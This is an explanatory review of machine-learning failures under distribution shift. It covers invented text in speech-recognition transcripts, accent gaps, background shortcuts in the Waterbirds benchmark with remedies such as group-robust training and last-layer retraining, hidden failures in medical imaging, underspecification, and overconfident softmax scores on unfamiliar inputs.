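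The problem is hard to see in standard test collections because their makers trim the recordings to the parts with speech. Zolkepli searched transcripts for long loops of repeated text and for words transcribed where there was no speech, and found them in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of noisy YouTube audio. The share was 0.41% in GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but contains trimmed speech.

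Invented text is no longer a problem specific to OpenAI, as Koenecke and colleagues believed it was in early 2024. For *HALAS* (2026), human annotators checked seven recent recognisers' transcripts of real speech and found invented text from every recogniser. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, reports that a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR produced text for 25.2% of recordings that contained only noise.

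Estimates of how often transcripts of ordinary speech contain invented text depend on how researchers define it. According to *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (2026), the HALAS annotators marked 23.8% of Whisper large-v3's transcripts of company earnings calls as containing invented text. Zolkepli's automatic search of the same collection of calls used a much narrower definition and flagged 0.39%.

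Speech recognisers whose decoders began as large language models can fail in further ways. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (Kuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which such recognisers translated speech that mixed Chinese and English, or followed the spoken instruction "please translate" instead of transcribing it. A translation can be fluent even though the speaker never said those words. The researchers selected these cases to probe weaknesses, so the cases don't show how common the failures are.

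Training a speech recogniser to write nothing when there is no speech can also make it miss real speech. One Malay version of Whisper, whose training included speechless audio, wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-speech sounds. But it also recovered only 41.1% of phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. To address this, Zolkepli trained models on both speechless audio and spoken examples of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words for 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for 47.8% of a set of real recordings without speech.

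It may also be possible to warn readers about invented text. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, found that the encoder's internal signals can be used to distinguish non-speech audio that triggers invented text from non-speech audio that doesn't. An ordinary transcript doesn't include this information. Adjusting the signals cut large-v3's rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 86.9% to 27.3%.

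### Language-model decoders and accents

Large language models learn mostly from standard written English, so a decoder built from one might serve other varieties of English worse. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine speech recognisers on about 43,000 recordings. These came from Meta's Fair-Speech collection, in which Americans from seven ethnic groups read the same prompts, and from Common Voice, in which volunteers with six accents read varied sentences. The table gives the word error rate (WER) for the two ethnic groups most discussed in the US debate and for two accents.

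| Recogniser | Source of its language model | White | Black | US accent | Indian accent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | None | 26.3% | 41.6% | 16.4% | 25.2% |
| Whisper small | Transcripts | 10.5% | 18.6% | 11.5% | 17.6% |
| Whisper medium | Transcripts | 9.8% | 12.4% | 8.8% | 13.2% |
| Whisper large-v3 | Transcripts | 9.4% | 10.2% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR 0.6B | Text | 3.0% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 11.1% |
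| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Text | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | Text | 4.9% | 11.7% | 5.8% | 7.2% |
| Granite 2B | Text | 10.0% | 13.4% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| Granite 8B | Text | 7.6% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Black speakers had the highest error rate of the seven ethnic groups with every recogniser. Ginjala and colleagues nevertheless conclude that decoders pretrained on text don't widen racial gaps. They measure the gap as the highest group's error rate divided by the lowest group's, and this ratio was lower for Granite 8B (2.28) than for Whisper large-v3 (3.13). But the difference in error rate between Black and white speakers suggests otherwise, as it was 0.8 points with Whisper large-v3 and between 3.4 and 8.0 points with the five pretrained decoders. A wide gap doesn't always mean worse results for Black speakers, since Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had the lowest error rate for them of all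 nine systems, and its gap is wide because its error rate for white speakers was even lower. The systems also differ in training data, so the study can't isolate the effect of the decoder.

Whisper large-v3 did worse on Indian accents than the smaller Whisper medium, with an error rate of 19.0% against 13.2%. Large-v3 substituted fewer words than medium. The difference comes from insertions, of which large-v3 made 495 in 511 recordings and medium made 79. Of those 495 words, 43% belonged to loops such as "the 1st day of the 1st day of", and another 48% were small grammatical words. The rest changed the content more seriously, as when "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens".

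Ginjala and colleagues attribute the loops to the decoder repeating itself when the sound is unlike its training data. That doesn't explain why Whisper medium wrote no loops on the same recordings. The difference between the two models is also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for large-v3 runs from 9.5% to 43.5% and contains medium's entire interval. An interval that wide suggests a few recordings account for many of the errors. Zolkepli found this pattern in the Malay version of Whisper, where about 1% of recordings raised the WER on one test from 33.9% to 60.7%.

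Other evidence suggests that the recordings matter more than the accent. In the call-centre test, large-v3's error rate on Indian English was only 11.9%. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted a silence three-quarters as long as each recording, the model's error rate fell to 14.5% for Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England. A fixed weakness with Indian accents would not produce this pattern. Large-v3 seems prone to loops that small details of a recording can trigger.

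The inserted silence was one of twelve kinds of damage, made up of three levels each of noise, echo, silence and blanked-out sound. With 30% of the sound blanked out, Whisper small inserted 51,797 words into the Fair-Speech transcripts, 86% of them in loops. Qwen3-ASR 1.7B inserted 1,353, 3% of them in loops. A reader will notice a phrase that repeats a hundred times, but most of Qwen's insertions were grammatical words and plausible content, which are harder to spot.

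Granite also has a pretrained decoder, but about half of its insertions were loops. The researchers suspect that it compresses the sound too much before passing it to the decoder. Blanking out 30% of the sound narrowed the relative gaps between ethnic groups in every system, but only because the transcripts became bad for everyone.

### What word error rate leaves out

Word error rate (WER) can understate or overstate the seriousness of invented text. If a recogniser adds a false ten-word sentence to one of a hundred recordings, each 100 words long, its WER rises by 0.1 percentage points. If it instead repeats a phrase until it has added 500 words, the WER rises by five points, although the repetition is much less likely to fool anyone. WER is undefined for a recording without speech, because the formula divides by the number of words spoken.

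In *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that audits should also report a *hallucination rate*, the share of recordings whose transcripts contain any invented text. They point out that counting inserted words isn't enough, because a recogniser that transcribes one stutter too many also inserts words. They recommend adding measures of lost meaning, breaking results down into smaller groups, and checking whether the ranking of systems changes with how auditors clean up the text. For example, the people with aphasia they surveyed preferred transcripts without fillers and repetitions, and leaving these out reversed the ranking of Whisper and Amazon's system.

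Word error rate (WER) can fail to reveal invented text. An audit in October 2023 tested six commercial speech-to-text services on AphasiaBank recordings. Whisper's WER was 14% for people with aphasia and 6% for the control group, among the three lowest for both groups. It was also the only service in which the audit found invented text. A hospital that compared only the WERs would have preferred Whisper to the services from Amazon, Microsoft and AssemblyAI.

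The auditors found invented text in 56 of 6,185 recordings, and 53 of the 56 were of people with aphasia. Most of it was conspicuous, since 35 cases were in another language and 16 were video captions or website text. Only two were plausible continuations of what the speaker had said. This partly supports *Calm-Whisper* (2025), which says that reviewers can recognise most text that Whisper invents during speech. But the auditors listened only to recordings whose transcripts had scored very badly on automatic measures. A short, plausible addition to a long transcript would barely change those scores, so the audit could easily have missed the invented text that readers are least likely to notice.

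In the same audit, the researchers altered 241 recordings in seven ways to test what triggers invented text. It became significantly more common when there was noise throughout a recording or when the recording was cut off mid-sentence. In the cut-off recordings, Whisper sometimes supplied a word or two for the missing end.

### Medical notes without a recording

Nabla, which sells software for transcribing medical consultations, built its tool on Whisper. Mei and colleagues cite a 2024 Associated Press investigation, which found that more than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems had used the tool for over 7 million visits. The Associated Press reported that Nabla erased the original audio and gave data safety as the reason. One of the investigation's two reporters, Hilke Schellmann, also co-authored both AphasiaBank studies.

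Nobody can therefore count how many of those transcripts contain invented text. The rates from AphasiaBank are a poor substitute, since consultations differ from research interviews and Whisper has changed since 2023. The AphasiaBank transcripts do show what such an error could look like in a medical record. One speaker described a viral illness, and Whisper added that the speaker had taken "Hyperactivated Antibiotics", a drug that doesn't exist.

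Deleting recordings protects patients' privacy, but it leaves the clinician's memory as the main check on the note. A doctor who reads the draft straight after the visit may notice a drug that nobody mentioned. If the doctor misses it, a colleague who opens the record a year later has only the text, and the false entry would look like any other prescription if it names a real drug.

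## Bird photographs: a controlled test of why some groups fail

Speakers with different accents also differ in vocabulary, microphones and much else, so researchers can't easily tell how much of an accent gap comes from any one cause. Photographs allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can cut out an object and change only its background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) did this with birds in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They built a shortcut into the training images and measured how badly a network failed on images where the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

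### Four groups of birds

The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, from landbirds. The researchers cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a picture of water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The collection, called Waterbirds, therefore has two large groups and two small ones:

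| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so there are enough images to measure the rare groups. The researchers calculate average accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training set.

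The model was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. After 300 passes through the bird pictures, it classified every training image correctly. On new images, its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The average is less impressive than it looks, because a program that classified each photo by its background alone would average 95% while getting every bird in the two small groups wrong. If the network's worst group was waterbirds on land, as in the researchers' later tests, a 40% error rate there added only about half a percentage point to the average error.

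### How the shortcut takes hold

Water and forest are easy to tell apart, and the background gives the right answer for 95% of the training images, so relying on it lowers the average loss quickly. When the researchers stopped ordinary training after one pass, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the figures for the background-only program. The shortage of waterbirds can't explain these results, because a program that called every bird a landbird would have an average accuracy of only 77%.

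From then on, most of the remaining loss comes from the 240 images in the two small groups. The network can reduce this loss by learning what waterbirds look like, or by memorising individual images from these groups using details that don't help with new ones. The final network seems to have done some of both. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 6.7% to 60.0% on new images, but reached 100% on the training images.

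A network with enough capacity to learn the birds properly may still rely on the background and memorise the exceptions. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, argue that this happens because large models tend towards whichever solution needs the least memorising. A network that uses the background has to memorise 240 exceptions, while one that uses the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to identify. If there are more than 240 of those images, using the background requires less memorising.

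The researchers tested this on artificial data, where each of 3,000 examples had a noisy but valid feature and a clear shortcut that was right 90% of the time. The best small model had an error rate of 28.5% on its worst group. Much larger models had an error rate of about 55% on theirs, even though their average error was lower. When the researchers replaced the shortcut with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did best on the worst group too. In these tests, larger models therefore did worse on the worst group only when the shortcut was clear and had few exceptions.

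In these experiments, training gave extra weight to the small groups. Without that weighting, models of every size did badly on them, so size alone isn't the root of the problem. With the extra weight, a small model can't memorise the exceptions and has to find a feature that works for all the groups, while a large model can memorise them and keep using the shortcut.

This suggests that throwing away most of the data could help, if every group is left with as many images as the smallest. Half of the images then contradict the link between bird and background, so relying on the background no longer reduces how much the model has to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues found that a large model trained on less than 5% of the images did about as well as a small model trained on all of them, both on average and in the worst group.

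### Training for the worst group

A less wasteful remedy is to minimise the largest group loss instead of the average. This *group-robust training* looks for the weights w that achieve

min over w of [ max over g of L_g(w) ]

where L_g(w) is the expected loss in group g. An improvement for landbirds on land is worth nothing here unless they are the group with the highest loss.

The training program keeps a number q for each group. At each step it takes an example, raises the q of that example's group by an amount that grows with the loss, and rescales all the q's so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network's weights in proportion to that group's q. A group that keeps producing high losses soon dominates training. The program needs a group label for every training image, but the finished network doesn't need one for a new image.

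Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues compared the two objectives under three settings:

| Setting | Ordinary: average | Ordinary: worst group | Group-robust: average | Group-robust: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 300 passes | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass only | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Under standard settings the new objective helped somewhat on Waterbirds but not on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The network had to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up less than 1% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 41.1% with either objective. This happened because a network that classifies every training image correctly has almost no loss in any group. Even the largest group loss is close to zero, so the new objective has almost nothing to reduce. The errors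 appear only on new images, which are not used in training.

Group-robust training therefore needs *regularisation*, which stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly. One method adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. The researchers raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1. The other method, early stopping, ends training sooner.

When a network can't classify every training image correctly, the training objective affects which groups it gets wrong. Under the strong penalty, the network with ordinary training classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images correctly, compared with 97.5% for group-robust training, and most of that advantage carried over to new images. The same penalty reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on the small groups from 60.0% to 21.3%. Regularisation is a standard way to reduce memorising, and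 an engineer who applied it here and checked only average accuracy would have seen a drop of 1.6 points.

Small groups still lost more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, the smallest group lost 15.4 points and the largest lost 1.0. To compensate, the researchers added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant they tuned. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%.

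Group-robust training doesn't need perfect group labels. In one CelebA test, the researchers replaced gender with whether the person wore lipstick and added four irrelevant traits, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct groups and 37.8% with ordinary training. But the method needs examples of the rare groups. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), its worst-group accuracy fell from 82.2% to 27.6% when the two small groups were left out of the Waterbirds training set.

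### Retraining only the last layer

A network that had learned nothing useful about birds would have to be retrained. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested for this by replacing the background with plain grey. A network trained on the usual 95% match between bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network trained on a 100% match, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Training on grey backgrounds from the start gave 95.5%, which is only slightly better. Both networks could recognise the birds, but a conflicting background often overrode that information.

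The earlier layers of an image classifier turn the picture into a list of numbers called features. To score each possible answer, the last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Kirichenko and colleagues kept the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer trained on a small set of images, with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, slightly above the 91.4% they list for a well-tuned version of group-robust training. Earlier work had reached 89.1% with ordinary training on equal-sized groups, which leaves at most 224 Waterbirds images.

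This changes the explanation based on memorising. The network learned both the bird and the background, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. The repair is to fit a new last layer, which takes minutes even for a large collection.

The bird features may partly have come from ImageNet, which the network was trained on before Waterbirds. To test this, the researchers trained networks from scratch on two-part images, with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below. When the harder picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, a new last layer could recover it even if the top digit had matched the answer in every training image. When the harder picture was a photograph of a car or a truck, this worked well only if the top digit had failed to match the answer in some training images. A shortcut can therefore keep a network from learning the harder feature well if it is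 easy enough and never fails in training.

The retrained network's average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. When most waterbirds are photographed on water, the background is evidence of the type of bird, and a network that ignores it will make more mistakes overall. As with the invented speech recogniser, the setting that works better for the worst group has lower average accuracy.

### Groups nobody labelled

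All of these remedies use group labels somewhere. Methods that train without them generally still use them to choose settings, and Waterbirds includes a balanced set of images for that purpose. But a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier may not know which groups to look for.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a study of a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 conditions, including pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung. A radiologist looked through the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The collection had no label for drains, so the radiologist labeled the test images for them.

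The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1. The AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. When the network predicted a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% of the time if there wasn't.

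In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains, so the overall figure mostly describes patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, and the main reason to want such a tool is to find cases nobody has noticed. If the tool missed one, the failure would be silent unless a radiologist also read the image.

The result is consistent with the model using drains as a shortcut, but doesn't prove that it did. Nobody edited the drains out of the X-rays to see whether the scores fell, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with backgrounds. The scores could also differ because untreated collapses are smaller and harder to see, or because cases with drains had more accurate labels, as the researchers suspected.

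Their other examples show that hidden groups can fail for different reasons, and that a group's size is a poor guide to whether a medical network will fail on it. A hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. A network trained to spot abnormal bone X-rays did worst on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43% of the abnormal cases. Its AUC for that group was 0.76, probably in part because the original labels had marked only 60% of those cases as abnormal. Its AUC was 0.98 for metal implants, which made up 11% of the abnormal cases.

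Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for hidden groups:

- Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label them in the test set, which finds only the groups they think of.
- A specialist can review the mistakes for patterns, as happened with the drains, but may miss a rare group.
- Software can sort the test images into clusters by their internal features and compare error rates. Among the collapsed lungs, 17% of a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% of a low-error one. On the bone X-rays, clustering barely separated the groups at all.

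The problem remains open. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which proposes a newer way to find such groups in medical images, notes that important failures don't always correlate with the patient and scanner information available to developers.

### Equal scores, different failures

In Waterbirds, relying on the background lowers the average loss, so any network trained in the ordinary way should show a similar weakness. Other failures vary between copies of the same network. Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order, and a number called the seed sets both. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed.

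On the ordinary test set, the copies were almost equally accurate, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was almost useless for predicting its rank on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*. Many settings of the weights do equally well on the test set, and nothing in the training data favours the ones that will also work elsewhere. Which setting training produces then depends on the random seed.

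The same thing happened in a medical system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten copies performed similarly on pictures from the four types of camera used in training, but differed more on a fifth type. Two of them gave well-matched probabilities for the familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied more in accuracy for some skin types than they did overall, but this evidence is weaker because chance could explain the spread for most of those types.

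For a safety-critical product, a successful field test therefore covers only the trained network that engineers tested. If they retrain it with the same code and data, the new network can match the old one's accuracy and still behave differently in fog or with a new camera.

### When ordinary accuracy is a good guide

Strong evidence supports the other side. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, on pairs of test sets, one resembling the training data and the other drawn from a shifted distribution. On many pairs, a model's accuracy on the first set almost completely determined its accuracy on the second.

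The researchers summarised each pair by R², which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a straight line. For ImageNet and a newly collected copy of its test set, R² was 0.996 across 219 models. For satellite images from later years, it was 0.984 across 162 models. The satellite result is especially relevant here because the researchers scored each model on the region of the world where it did worst. Larger networks, longer training and more data moved models along the line without shifting it.

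They also proved that such a line appears in a simplified setting where the two classes are clouds of points and the model separates them with a flat boundary:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

Here Φ⁻¹ is a function that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and the shift multiplies the distance between the classes by α and the noise by γ. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy before the shift falls to about 87.5%, and a model with 98% falls to about 92.5%, so the second model is still more accurate.

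The proof also assumes that the shift moves the data in a random direction, unrelated to what the model has learned. Waterbirds breaks that assumption because the small groups reverse the feature that the network relies on. In the table of training settings above, the networks with the highest average accuracy did not have the highest accuracy on the worst group.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one task, models had to detect tumours in images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals used in training had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy at a new hospital, which stained and scanned its tissue differently. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Adding random noise to small photographs also weakened the relationship, to an R² of 0.44. The R² returned to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photographs.

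The relationship can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can cause models that do better on ordinary data to do worse on shifted data. Shortcuts can have the same effect.

These results are compatible with underspecification because Miller and colleagues compared models whose ordinary accuracy varied widely, while D'Amour and colleagues compared copies that were practically tied. D'Amour and colleagues also tested a much larger network, which scored 86.2% on ImageNet against ResNet-50's 75.9%. On pixelated images it scored 55.5% against 19.7%, a difference far larger than the spread between copies of either network. A big gain in ordinary accuracy is therefore a good sign for many kinds of shift, but a tie in ordinary accuracy is little evidence that two models will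 handle a shift equally well.

Recent progress mostly fits this pattern. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a large vision model from Meta that scored 88.4% on ImageNet, only 1.1 points above its predecessor. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, it scored 79.0%, up from its predecessor's 66.4%. The gain was much larger on ObjectNet, probably because the model had learned from far more varied images than ImageNet contains.

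### Newer vision models on the same birds

Better general accuracy has not removed the background shortcut. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models trained on images paired with text. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| How the model was used | CLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching images to text, no bird training | 51.3% | 50.9% |
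| New last layer, ordinary training, 95% match | 61.6% | 67.4% |
| New last layer, ordinary training, 100% match | 24.5% | 21.9% |
| New last layer, balanced images | 91.3% | 92.2% |
| Model retrained to ignore backgrounds, 95% match | 92.1% | 93.2% |
| Model retrained to ignore backgrounds, 100% match | 91.8% | 92.7% |

Without any training on the skewed images, both models scored close to chance on their worst group. They must have learned the link between birds and backgrounds elsewhere, though the unusual word "waterbird" may also have made the matching harder. With a last layer trained in the ordinary way, CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 61.6%, hardly better than ResNet-50's 60.0% in 2019. Training that layer on balanced images raised it by 30 points, so the finding of Kirichenko and colleagues still holds for newer models: they already have the needed features, but ordinary training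 on skewed data gives those features too little weight. These were fairly small versions of both models, and larger ones may do better.

The last two rows show results for a method designed for cases where no exceptions exist. Zaazou and Thomas pasted each object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the model's features over all the versions, which largely cancelled out the backgrounds. They then trained the model to produce that average on any background. The method can remove the influence of a forest background but not of hair colour, because it works only when the shortcut is in a part of the picture separate from the object.

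The correction helped less on real photographs. For two similar songbirds, the brambling and the bulbul, it raised SigLIP 2's worst-group accuracy from 36.3% to 56.7% without further training on birds. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) describes another correction, which raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by an average of 32.3 points across several model sizes.

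Models that answer questions about pictures in ordinary language have the same weakness. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) found that such models recognised objects less often without the things that usually appear with them. When the object itself was absent, the presence of those things made the models more than ten times as likely to report seeing it. As with invented text in a transcript, the reader has little reason to doubt a reported object that fits the scene.

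Training on many different shortcuts can help with new ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports that two such models, from Meta and Alibaba, became more accurate on kinds of shortcut missing from their extra training. But their accuracy on ordinary pictures fell as the share of shortcut examples rose.

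## Confidence scores on unfamiliar inputs

A network's confidence usually falls on unfamiliar inputs, but often by too little to be useful, partly because of the formula that produces the score. If confidence fell whenever the network's answers got worse, the failures in the earlier sections would be much less dangerous. A bird classifier could withhold its label for a puffin in a forest, and an X-ray tool could refer an image of a collapsed lung without a drain to a radiologist.

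### How softmax turns scores into confidence

The last layer of a classifier gives each possible answer a raw score, which can be any number. A formula called *softmax* converts these scores into percentages:

confidence in class k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z_K))

Here z is a raw score, K is the number of classes and e is about 2.718. Suppose a car's camera network has three classes and gives an image these scores:

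| Class | Score z | e^z | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | 54.6 | 84.4% |
| Cyclist | 2 | 7.4 | 11.4% |
| Car | 1 | 2.7 | 4.2% |
| Total | | 64.7 | 100% |

Softmax divides each class's e^z by the sum of e^z over all classes, so the percentages add up to 100% for any image. If the classes are pedestrian, cyclist and car, softmax still divides 100% among those three for an image of a fallen tree, unless engineers add a "none of these" class.

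Softmax confidence also depends only on the differences between scores, not on their overall level. Suppose the tree gets scores of 1, −1 and −2, each three lower than in the table. The confidence in "pedestrian" is still 84.4%, because lowering every score by three divides every e^z by the same number. Larger differences give higher confidence. Doubling the original scores to 8, 4 and 2 raises it to 98.0%, and tripling them raises it to 99.7%.

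### Near-certainty far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this effect can push the confidence scores of ReLU networks, a common type, close to 100%. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

For a given input, some of the network's ReLUs pass on the number they receive and the others output zero. For all inputs that produce the same pattern, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so every class score is a linear function of the input. The finitely many patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides.

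Now take one input and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor α, which moves it outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually reach one that it never leaves. From there on, the score of class k is

z_k = α s_k + a_k

where s_k and a_k are fixed for that direction. The gap between the leading class and any other grows in proportion to α, and the confidence approaches 100%.

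For example, let the three slopes s be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and let every a be 1. The confidence in the first class is 38% when α is 1, 71% when α is 10 and 99.995% when α is 100. These inputs differ only in scale, so the higher confidence doesn't reflect better evidence for the first class.

The theorem requires that, within a region, no two classes have scores that respond identically to every change in the input, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement. The input must also be free to grow without limit. The result holds for almost every direction, excluding exact ties.

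Photographs don't meet the last condition because a pixel has a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, as the researchers note. It also covers only inputs that are unfamiliar because their values have been scaled up, whereas fog changes an image of a road in other ways. It doesn't cover transformers, the design behind most current large models, because they use operations other than ReLU. The theorem shows that nothing in a ReLU network's design lowers its confidence far from its training data, but it can't be used to predict the network's confidence on a photograph of a fallen tree.

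In one study, a network classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, with an error rate of 8.9%. Its average confidence was 94.9% on test images from the same collection, 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise. None of the ten categories was correct for the house numbers or the noise. A confidence threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

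Hein and colleagues then also trained the network on noise images, penalizing it for confident predictions on them. Its confidence on noise fell to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its confidence on house numbers fell to 26.3%. The error rate on ordinary images did not rise. But a camera on a road is far more likely to record an unfamiliar object than random noise, and confidence was still 76.4% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look similar to the training photographs but show other kinds of object.

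### Calibration under shift

High confidence is a problem only if accuracy is lower. *Calibration* is the agreement between the two: answers given at 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. To measure it, researchers sort a network's answers into buckets by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bucket with the share of right answers. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bucket:

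calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bucket b and N is the total. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers have an average confidence of 95% and 93% of them are right, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 70% and 60% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2 percentage points.

A low calibration error doesn't make a confidence score useful. If 90% of images contain no pedestrian, a detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated but misses every pedestrian.

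A standard fix is *temperature scaling*, which divides all the raw scores by one number, T, before softmax. Engineers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out images. With T = 2, the 84.4% for "pedestrian" would fall to 62.9%, and the order of the classes would stay the same.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether such repairs still work under a distribution shift. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. Calibration got worse as the distortion grew, for every method they used. The table gives the median calibration error across the distortions, in percentage points, and the upper quartile, which is the error that a quarter of the distortions exceeded.

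| Method | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 10.2 | 16.4 | 12.7 | 28.8 |
| Temperature scaling | 7.2 | 12.9 | 4.9 | 18.0 |
| Dropout | 4.3 | 10.9 | 3.4 | 17.4 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.2 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 11.0 |

Dropout here means running one network many times with random parts switched off and averaging the results. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks trained from different random starting weights. This probably helps because the networks' predictions are similar on familiar images but differ on distorted ones, as D'Amour and colleagues found with pixelated pictures. When the predictions differ, their average is less confident. Five networks gave most of the benefit but required five times the computation. Doubling the width of a single network did not improve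 its calibration under strong distortion.

Some inputs, unlike distorted photographs, belong to none of the network's classes. Ovadia and colleagues also trained classifiers to identify ten kinds of bacteria from DNA, then tested them on a mixture of those bacteria and 60 kinds that were not in the training data. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

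The problem persists in newer and larger networks. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, including several recent designs. They set the confidence threshold so that 95% of ordinary ImageNet pictures passed, and on average more than 60% of pictures from other sources passed too. Confidence therefore did a poor job of separating familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, though the test didn't measure calibration error.

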